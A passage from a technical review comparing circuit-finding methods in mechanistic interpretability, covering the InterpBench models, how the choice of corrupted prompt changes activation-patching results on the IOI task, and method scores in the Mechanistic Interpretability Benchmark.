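Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to imitate the compiled one component by component. They match each component of the circuit with one in the same layer of the new model, which has up to four heads per layer, so some heads stay outside the circuit. One part of the training loss penalises wrong answers. Another requires matched components to respond in the same way to patching:

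$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the compiled model, $N$ is the new one, and $\Pi(V)$ is the counterpart of component $V$. The subscript $V \leftarrow s$ means that the model runs on input $b$ while $V$ has the activation it would have on another input $s$. If $b$ is "x a x", $s$ is "a a a" and $V$ is the MLP that marks each "x", both models should output 0, 0, 0.

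This loss never touches the components outside the circuit, which can therefore take over part of the computation. The strictness loss prevents this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $U$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ the correct output for $b$. Patching an unused head should leave the answer at 1, 1/2, 2/3. Gupta and colleagues call the full procedure strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit had clear effects on the output.

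The collection contains 86 models, of which 85 come from RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an existing collection.

The circuits are known only for the kind of patching used in training. With zero ablation, some components outside the circuit matter a great deal. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Replacing a single outside component with its average had almost no effect in any of the 16 main models, but replacing all of them at once changed the outputs. In the fraction-of-"x" model, no answers then stayed within 0.05 of the right value, and 84% stayed within 0.25, though an error of 0.25 is large for an answer between 0 and 1.

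### Five methods on sixteen models

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, node-wise subnetwork probing and a version that masks edges. They scored each method by its AUC for recovering the circuit's edges. They converted the output of node-wise probing to edges as Conmy and colleagues did.

The table compares each pair of methods and lists the better performer first. The effect size is the probability that a score drawn at random from the first method's 16 scores is higher than one drawn at random from the second's, so 0.5 means no difference.

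| Pair | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| ACDC over edge-wise probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| ACDC over node-wise probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| ACDC over EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG over edge-wise probing | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| EAP-IG over node-wise probing | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.0006 | 0.89 |
| Edge-wise over node-wise probing | 0.016 | 0.65 |
| Edge-wise probing over EAP | 0.00003 | 0.89 |
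| Node-wise probing over EAP | 0.00015 | 0.84 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and edge-wise probing are close together at the top, followed by node-wise probing and then, far behind, EAP. Gupta and colleagues count ACDC's lead over edge-wise probing as significant, but ten comparisons at the 5% level can produce false positives. Dividing the threshold by ten to correct for this makes that lead non-significant. Six differences remain significant: EAP does worse than each of the other four methods, and node-wise probing does worse than ACDC and EAP-IG.

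The paper says that its p-values come from a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples. But with 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.54 would give a p-value of about 0.7 in a U-test, not the reported 0.028. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model, fits the reported numbers much better. It also suits this design, since every method ran on the same models.

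If that is the test, some of the p-values show how often individual models go against the ranking. Sixteen models allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of wins and losses. The smallest possible p-value, 2/65,536 or 0.00003, occurs only when one method wins on every model. Edge-wise probing against EAP has this value, so edge-wise probing won on all 16. ACDC against EAP has the next possible value, 4/65,536, so EAP won on exactly one model, and by less than any of its losses. By the same reasoning, EAP beat node-wise probing on one or two models, and node-wise probing beat ACDC on one to three. The p-values for ACDC against EAP-IG and against edge-wise probing do not match any such count, probably because of tied scores on at least one model.

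Gupta and colleagues discuss only one exception, a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, on which every method except EAP beat ACDC. They leave the reason to future work.

EAP may have come last partly because of how these models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because training continued until the models passed every patching test on the validation data. Small gradients would affect EAP but not ACDC, and EAP-IG seems to have avoided the problem by averaging gradients over several points.

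Many of the 16 models are also similar to one another. In eight of them, the largest and smallest effects inside the circuit are identical under every ablation, so the circuit probably has only one component. Most of these tasks, such as labelling a token by the sentiment of its emoji, need no information from other positions. Winning on all 16 models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their circuits were unrelated.

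### A second ranking in 2026

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in the wider collection. Of the 84 program-based models they considered, 48 have the same circuit as one of eight others once the query, key and value inputs of each head are merged. For example, the separate models for doubling, tripling, squaring and cubing each number share a circuit. They reran the five methods on a test set of 16 models, no two alike, 15 of them from InterpBench.

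| Method | AUC, all thresholds (median) | Average precision (mean) | CMD (mean, lower is better) | Precision at the true size (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | **0.979** | 0.581 | **0.043** | **0.708** |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | **0.615** | 0.054 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.600 |
| Edge-wise probing | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| Node-wise probing | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.138 | 0.500 |

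Average precision summarises how many of the selected edges are correct as the circuit grows. The last column shows the results when each method is limited to circuits no larger than the true one.

ACDC and EAP-IG again beat node-wise probing on every measure in the table. EAP was last in the 2024 ranking, but in the 2026 results it is ahead of both probing methods on AUC and last on CMD. The models and some details of the scoring changed between the two studies, so it is unclear why EAP moved up on AUC. Within the 2026 results, the models and methods are the same for both measures. Kendall's tau between the AUC and CMD orders is 0.4, because three of the ten pairs of methods change order.

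These flips may occur because subnetwork probing trains its mask to preserve the model's behaviour, which is close to what CMD measures. A circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the known edges. A method's rank can therefore depend on whether the score matches the method's training objective, even when the correct circuit is known.

The ranking also depends on which points make up the ROC curve. Tan and colleagues built their main curves from the ten circuit sizes in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and EAP-IG had the highest median. When they used all available thresholds, ACDC ranked first. The ten sizes suit large models better. The median graph in this test set has 262 edges, so the two smallest sizes, 0.1% and 0.2%, allow less than one edge.

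The paper's two new methods were affected too. One trains a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and edges, on the known circuits of other models. The other adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining such networks. With ten sizes, the new methods had median AUCs of 0.946 and 0.950, higher than those of ACDC and EAP. With all thresholds, they fell behind ACDC and EAP, and PGExplainer dropped to 0.887.

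AUC can also be high when the recovered circuits are poor, because most edges are easy to reject. The true circuit contains a median of 5.7% of the edges. When EAP-IG selected as many edges as the true circuit has, it found a median of 58% of the correct ones, even though its AUC was 0.975.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also uses InterpBench, adding descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits. It ranks agents that explain circuits rather than methods that find them.

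### One synthetic IOI model beside GPT-2

Mueller and colleagues included one InterpBench-style model in their benchmark, trained to implement a known IOI circuit. They wanted to measure completeness, or whether a circuit contains everything that matters for the task, and had no practical way to do so without knowing the true circuit. With a known circuit, they could use the AUC, which directly penalises missing edges. The table shows this model alongside GPT-2 small, for which they measured CMD. Unless otherwise marked in the table, all methods replace activations using corrupted prompts.

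| Method | AUC, synthetic IOI model | CMD, GPT-2 small on IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | **0.81** | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, learned constant activations | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 |
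| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | **0.02** |

Exact edge patching has the worst score on the synthetic model and the best on GPT-2 small, where it also has the best CPR, 2.30. Its AUC of 0.28 on the synthetic model is well below chance, so it tended to rank edges outside the circuit above those inside it. The two EAP variants with other replacement activations are just behind the leader on the synthetic model but far behind the other edge-based versions on GPT-2 small. Apart from these three methods and IFR, the two columns agree fairly well.

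The columns use different measures, so they don't establish that exact patching works on real models and fails on synthetic ones. The results of Tan and colleagues show how much a change of measure alone can alter a ranking. Exact patching also did poorly on a trained model performing the same task, with a CMD of 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest two causes that could apply to any model: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately.

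The evidence for EAP-IG-activations' first place is even weaker. It leads EAP with average activations by 0.03, on one model. In the same column, random scores came out at 0.44, which is 0.06 below the 0.5 they should average. The InterpBench rankings can't confirm or refute this result, because both studies used the EAP-IG variant from Miller and colleagues' software, which differs from both versions in the benchmark.

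### Whether the rankings transfer to trained models

Gupta and colleagues have some evidence against the objection that synthetic models are too unlike trained ones. For the fraction-of-"x" task, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the SIIT model and an ordinarily trained one was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. They also removed the nodes that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and tracked each model's accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracy of SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

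These checks are not very demanding. Models trained without the strictness loss scored slightly better on both, even though they don't implement the intended circuit properly. A model can therefore pass such checks whether or not its circuit is known.

SIIT models still differ from ordinary transformers in that each performs one small algorithm and has no normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Compiled models are even less like trained ones. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that interactions between a component and the rest of the model vanish in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs but discarded 22 of the resulting models, mostly because they failed to reproduce the program's behaviour. The available models therefore overrepresent circuits that are easy to train.

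Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not represent larger models, but they describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these small models will not produce faithful circuits in a state-of-the-art language model. This argument is too strong. EAP may have failed on their models because the gradients were unusually small, which need not happen elsewhere, and exact patching produced faithful circuits on GPT-2 small despite its AUC of 0.28 on the synthetic model. A bad score on InterpBench is a reason to look for a fault in the method, but not enough to reject it.

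The better defence is that no other models offer many tasks with known circuits. InterpBench can therefore show whether a method's lead holds across circuits of this kind, as ACDC's lead over node-wise probing does. This doesn't settle whether the lead also holds across corrupted prompts, because SIIT always takes its replacement activations from another input to the same task.

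## One task under different corrupted prompts

Most comparisons of circuit-finding methods use only one corruption rule per task, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the corrupted prompts. IOI makes this easier because researchers have corrupted the same kind of sentence in many ways. Their results show that the corrupted prompt changes which attention heads look important, but it is less clear whether it also changes which method looks best.

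### Eight corrupted versions of one sentence

Mueller and colleagues provide eight corrupted prompts for every IOI sentence in their benchmark. The table shows them for a prompt that begins with Nick and John spending time at a car dealership and ends "Nick offered a nail to", where the right answer is "John". The corrupted prompts change only the names. The last column gives the question a researcher can answer by patching with each one.

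| Change | First two names | Third name | Right answer | Which components… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | Nick, John | Nick | John | |
| New third name | Nick, John | Bob | none | use the fact that a name is repeated? |
| New names throughout | Max, Fred | Max | Fred | carry particular names? |
| First two names swapped | John, Nick | Nick | John | track whether the repeated name came first or second? |
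| Third name switched | Nick, John | John | Nick | track which name is repeated, by its identity or its position? |
| First two swapped, third switched | John, Nick | John | Nick | tell apart the same two names in exchanged roles? |
| New names, first two swapped | Fred, Max | Max | Fred | carry either names or positions? |
| New names, third switched | Max, Fred | Fred | Max | (same as the row above) |
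| All three changes | Fred, Max | Fred | Max | (same as "new names throughout") |

Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so each corruption rule can reveal different heads. Replacing Nick and John with Max and Fred reveals a head that copies "John" to the output, but not a head that records only that the repeated name came first, because that head's output barely changes. Swapping the first two names has the opposite effect, because "John" remains the right answer but the repeated name now comes second.

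If the benchmark draws Max and Fred at random, the eight rules produce only six different kinds of prompt, since swapping two random names still gives two random names. The benchmark's circuit rankings use only one of the eight rules, the one that introduces a new third name. Mueller and colleagues note that a random replacement name turns the task into choosing the right person over a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

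Another common rule, not among the eight, replaces all three names with unrelated ones, such as Max, Fred and Bob. The researchers who traced the IOI circuit by hand used this rule, and so did Conmy and colleagues, while Hanna and colleagues changed only the third name. Papers call both rules "ABC", so two sets of IOI results with that label can come from different corrupted prompts.

### Swapped names and random noise

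In the hand-traced circuit in GPT-2 small, duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that a name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. In the labels below, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

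In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the third name. Token replacement switched it to the other name in the sentence. Gaussian noise kept the name but added random numbers to its embedding, with a spread three times that of the embeddings. They then restored one head's clean output at a time in the corrupted run (denoising) and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

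| Metric | Only with replacement | With both | Only with noise | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | none | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | L3H0 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | L8H10, L9H9 | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L10H7, L11H10 | L0H10 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | L8H10, L9H9 | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L10H7 | L0H10, L3H0, L11H10 | 0.44 |

Replacement and noise give similar results when the metric is the logit difference, but very different results when it is probability. One reason is that replacement lowers the probability of the original answer to 0.03. A head that reduces this probability can't reduce it much further, so L11H10, a negative name mover, goes undetected. With three new names, the probability falls to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover is detected, although both still are with the logit difference.

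Noise can also make a helpful head appear harmful, as it does for the duplicate token head L0H10 when the metric is probability or KL divergence. On clean prompts, this head attends from the repeated name to its first occurrence, and noise largely destroys this pattern. The name movers give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. Under replacement they behave normally, but with the names' roles swapped. Under noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement, which keeps the model on the kind of input it normally receives.

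They also tried corrupting the first two names and leaving the third alone. With the logit difference, this revealed exactly five heads: the three name movers and the two negative name movers. None of the S-inhibition heads appeared, although three of them did when the third name changed. Of the nine heads in the two sets combined, three are in both, a Jaccard index of 0.33. In this experiment, which names were corrupted therefore mattered much more than whether they were corrupted by replacement or noise.

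The effect of noise is hard to predict on other tasks. On greater-than, noise and replacement mostly picked out different heads, and the noise results didn't match earlier findings about the circuit. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in the middle-layer MLPs two to five times higher than replacement did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J-6B, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

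Researchers must also choose the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the success of this kind of corruption depends heavily on the noise level. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. The overlaps varied most, relative to their average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Méloux et al. conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the corruption, and that changing the amplitude amounts to asking a different question.

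This result covers a range of noise amplitudes, but it doesn't show which one is right. The variation is an average over several tasks, so it isn't a measurement for IOI alone. A peak in the variation means that some pairs of circuits overlapped much more than others, but it doesn't by itself show how much a circuit found with weak noise differs from one found with strong noise.

### Noising, denoising and the interaction between them

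Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in a corrupted run, but most circuit methods estimate the effect of putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that these two procedures measure different things and explain how the corrupted prompt affects how far their results differ.

Consider one attention head. Its output can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and so can the input to the rest of the model, which gives four possible runs. Write $Y(r,h)$ for the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$ and the head has its output from prompt $h$, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted. The noising effect is the loss from corrupting the head in a clean run, and the denoising effect is the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run:

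$$\text{noising} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,x) \qquad\qquad \text{denoising} = Y(x,c) - Y(x,x)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,x) - Y(x,c) + Y(x,x)$$

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect because they prove that it measures only what passes through the head, while all information that bypasses the head stays at its corrupted value. In a transformer, some information always bypasses the head because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. The interaction measures how much the head's effect changes when that information switches from corrupted to clean.

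Two invented cases show how much the effects can differ. In the first, the logit difference is 4 only if the head and another component are both working. In the second, either one is enough.

| Case | Both clean | Only the head corrupted | Only the rest corrupted | Both corrupted | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

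The IOI circuit contains heads that noising misses because other heads can substitute for them, and heads that denoising misses because they need another head to have an effect. The next table gives effects measured in GPT-2 small over 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three new names in each corrupted prompt. The ranks in brackets run from the most positive effect to the most negative among all 144 heads.

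| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head. Restoring its clean output in a run with three unrelated names adds 2.575 to the logit difference, since the head writes the right name directly to the output. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which is 2.281 less. The head contributes much less when the rest of the model is running on the clean prompt, a pattern that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call backup compensation.

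L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. It helps detect the repeated name, but the corrupted prompt contains no repetition. Restoring this head alone has almost no effect because the heads it works with have nothing to act on. In a clean run, those heads depend on it, and corrupting it causes a drop of 1.082. Ranking heads by denoising would identify L9H9 and largely miss L5H5, while ranking them by noising would put L5H5 near the top and L9H6 near the bottom.

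### Why the interaction grows as prompts move apart

Let $\Psi$ be the logit difference as a function of the residual stream at the point where the head writes to it, and let $z'$ be the value of the stream on the corrupted prompt. Moving to the clean prompt changes the head's output by $\delta_M$ and everything else that reaches this point by $\delta_B$. The four runs then correspond to the corners of a parallelogram:

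$$\text{interaction} = \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_M) + \Psi(z')$$

If $\Psi$ is linear, the two changes simply add up and the interaction is zero. Otherwise it depends on the curvature of $\Psi$. Integrating the second derivatives over the parallelogram gives

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives. The interaction can be no larger than the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram.

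In a scalar example with $\Psi(z) = z^2$, $z' = 0$, $\delta_M = 1$ and $\delta_B = 2$, the interaction is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. Halving both distances gives 2.25 − 1 − 0.25 + 0 = 1, a quarter as much. When the prompts produce similar activations, both distances are short, which limits the interaction.

To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six IOI heads from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected from the formula, because $\delta_M$ changed while $\delta_B$ stayed the same.

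A long distance allows a large interaction but doesn't guarantee one. In 99 of the 129 Tracr models, the interaction is zero because the effects of a component and of the information that bypasses it add up. Noising and denoising therefore give the same scores in these models, whichever corrupted prompt a researcher chooses. Good results on such models are weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in GPT-2.

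### How the corrupted prompt changes the ranking of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in several models by noising and by denoising, using exact patching to avoid gradient errors. The table gives Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
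| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, start year ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, start year ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Each correlation compares noising with denoising under the same corruption, so 0.509 doesn't measure the agreement between name swaps and three new names. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small show that, for the same model and task, changing the corrupted prompt can turn near agreement between noising and denoising into substantial disagreement.

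Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the order of the tasks to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. This fits the two versions of IOI, but similarity is hard to judge from the text alone. The greater-than prompts differ in one two-digit number and the agreement prompts in one word, yet the correlation is 0.513 for greater-than and 0.996 for agreement. The mathematical result concerns the curvature and the distances between activations, and counting changed words is a poor substitute for measuring them.

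Rho also gives every head the same weight. Most heads outside the IOI circuit have effects near zero, so small differences could reorder them and lower the correlation without changing the account of the circuit. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, since L9H6 moves from 2nd to 142nd and L8H6 from 133rd to 1st.

The induction head L5H5 ranks second by noising effect when the corrupted prompt uses three new names. When the names are swapped instead, L5H5 and the other three induction heads fall outside the top 26. The hand-traced circuit has 26 heads, so choosing the same number from this ranking would leave out all four induction heads.

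Zhang and Nanda's results seem to conflict with this, because they also swapped names and detected L5H5. They used denoising, but the two patching directions mostly agree under name swaps, so direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The swaps may also have differed. Zhang and Nanda switched only the third name, which also changes whether the repeated name came first or second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say they swapped the name tokens. If they exchanged the two names everywhere in the sentence, the repeated name stayed in the same position, and a head that tracks this position would have produced almost the same output on both prompts. This is an inference, but it would account for both results.

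### From rankings of heads to rankings of methods

Zhang and Nanda compared sets of heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of heads, and Méloux and colleagues compared circuits. None of these results is a ranking of methods. The corrupted prompt could still affect which method ranks first, by changing either the correct answer or the accuracy of the methods' estimates.

The answer key for a Tracr model depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues, who write that "the ablation partly determines the task," explain why with a model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. An edge from the input to the model's attention head carries only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. Replacing the edge's activation with one from a corrupted prompt therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros destroys information the model needs. So the edge belongs in the answer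 key for zero ablation but not in the one for corrupted prompts.

The same applies to trained models. Miller and colleagues suggest replacing activations with zeros if the IOI circuit is meant to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and with averages if it is meant to cover only the choice between names. The replacement values also affect a finished circuit's faithfulness score. When they replaced everything outside the hand-traced IOI circuit, activations from single prompts with three new names gave lower faithfulness than averages over many such prompts. When they replaced edges instead of nodes, using averages and keeping the original token positions, the median score was well over 100%.

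Such a shift could reverse a ranking of methods on IOI, though this is an inference and no one has made this comparison. Suppose method A finds 24 of the 26 heads in the hand-traced circuit, including all four induction heads, and method B finds the 22 other heads but no induction heads. Method A wins by 24 to 22. If a researcher then builds a new key from name swaps, and it leaves out the induction heads but is otherwise the same, B finds all 22 heads, while A finds 20 and its four induction heads count as mistakes. B now wins, although neither method's output has changed. The noising results for L5H5 and the other induction heads make this kind of change in the key plausible.

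The corrupted prompt could also make gradient-based methods less accurate. EAP relies on the slope at the clean prompt, so its estimates get worse as the corrupted activation moves away from the clean one. For example, if the output is $z^2$ and the clean activation is 3, the slope is 6. If the corrupted activation is 2.9, EAP's estimate of the change is 0.60 and the true value is 0.59. If the corrupted activation is 2, the estimate is 6 and the true value is 5. Making the distance ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger. EAP-IG should lose less accuracy, and exact patching doesn't have this error, so EAP should fall behind both as the prompts move apart.

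This prediction is also an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. Méloux and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching in GPT-2 small and found that EAP's edge scores were much less consistent from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for an exact score, but often exceeded the mean for an EAP score. They did not measure how this difference in consistency changes with the distance between clean and corrupted prompts.

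Comparisons between tasks fit the prediction poorly. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP failed badly on subject-verb agreement, where the interaction is almost zero, and did about as well as EAP-IG on IOI. A small interaction doesn't guarantee accurate gradients, because the interaction depends on how a component combines with the paths that bypass it, while the error in EAP's estimate depends on how the output curves as that component alone changes. A proper test of the prediction would require a single task with corrupted prompts at several distances from the clean prompt.

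Exact patching avoids gradient errors but still scores each component separately. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 circuit heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. Scoring each head separately misses this change. Methods that train a mask over many components at once can account for such combined effects, so they might do better under corruptions that produce strong interactions, but this too is untested.

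Conmy and colleagues came closest to a direct test on IOI when they compared ACDC and HISP using KL divergence. The ranking of the two methods reversed when zeros replaced the corrupted activations, with the same task, model and answer key. However, there are doubts about HISP's scores with this metric, and the answer key came from prompts with three new names, which may have put methods at a disadvantage when they used zeros. The comparison also didn't test replacing one corrupted prompt with another.

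Méloux and colleagues varied the method and the replacement values separately on IOI. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG-inputs found the same 20 edges whether the replacements came from corrupted prompts or from averages. EAP with corrupted prompts found 12 edges, which had an overlap of 0.39 with those 20, so the method mattered more than the replacement here. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2 1B, however, EAP-IG-inputs found seven edges with corrupted prompts and six with averages taken at each position, and the two circuits shared only two edges. On greater-than, the team varied the method, the replacement and several other settings together. They reported how much the resulting circuits overlapped, but did not report which method came first under each replacement.

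None of these studies ranks several methods on one task under several rules for making corrupted prompts. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but without one it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between tasks comes from their corruption rules. EAP outperformed ACDC on greater-than with both kinds of corrupted start year, which is some evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the rule changes. However, the two comparisons also used different measures of success, so they don't isolate the effect of the corrupted prompt.

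## Four tasks and four models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Like most earlier comparisons, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses only one corruption rule per task for finding circuits. But it tests several tasks on several models, so researchers can study the effects of task and model separately.

### Eleven combinations of task and model

The circuit track has four tasks. Two, IOI and two-digit arithmetic, have long been popular in interpretability research. The other two are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with four options each. Mueller and colleagues chose these because few interpretability researchers had studied them. They score the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC separately.

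| Task | Models | Training prompts | Public test prompts | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 10,000 | 1,000 | new third name, no right answer |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions | 1,000 of each | two other numbers, different result |
| Multiple choice | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 | options reordered or relabelled, different label is right |
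| ARC Easy | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 | as for multiple choice |
| ARC Challenge | Llama | 1,119 | 586 | as for multiple choice |

Only 11 of the 20 possible cells exist. The benchmark covers models that get at least 75% of a task right, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). GPT-2 small gets 6% on multiple choice and 3% on ARC, so it appears only under IOI. Llama gets 71% on IOI, a little under the threshold, but it always picks the right name when choosing between the two in the sentence. Qwen and Gemma are missing from arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits.

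As a result, Llama is the only model with a score on every task, and IOI is the only task with a score for every model. The benchmark's evidence about tasks therefore comes mostly from Llama, and its evidence about models comes mostly from IOI.

### The CPR scores

The table gives CPR on the public test set. Higher is better, and the best score in each row is in bold. Unless its name indicates otherwise, a method that replaces activations takes the replacements from corrupted prompts. Every circuit is then evaluated with the same test, which uses corrupted prompts.

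| Cell | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP | EAP, average activations | EAP, learned constants | NAP-IG | NAP | IFR | UGS | Exact edge patching | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.97 | **2.30** | 0.25 |
| IOI, Qwen | **1.63** | **1.63** | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
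| IOI, Gemma | **3.20** | 2.07 | 1.29 | 0.68 | – | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.25 | – | – | 0.30 |
| IOI, Llama | **2.08** | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | – | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.09 | – | – | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.89 | – | – | 0.25 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.40 | **1.17** | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.33 | – | **1.71** | 1.47 | 0.38 | – | – | 0.32 |
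| Multiple choice, Llama | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.13 | – | **1.87** | 1.69 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.26 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 1.53 | **1.70** | 1.08 | 0.26 | – | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.34 | – | – | 0.32 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | **1.04** | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.34 | – | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | **0.98** | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – | – | 0.25 |

The gaps have practical causes. UGS needs more memory for the larger models than an 80-gigabyte graphics card has, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would have run for more than a week.

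EAP-IG-inputs has the best average, but it leads alone in only five of the 11 cells and ties for the lead in a sixth. Exact patching, UGS and EAP-IG-activations each lead one of the other five, and NAP-IG leads two. Some of these leads are tiny, such as UGS's 0.01 over EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice in Qwen, but NAP-IG beats EAP-IG-inputs by 0.82 on multiple choice in Llama.

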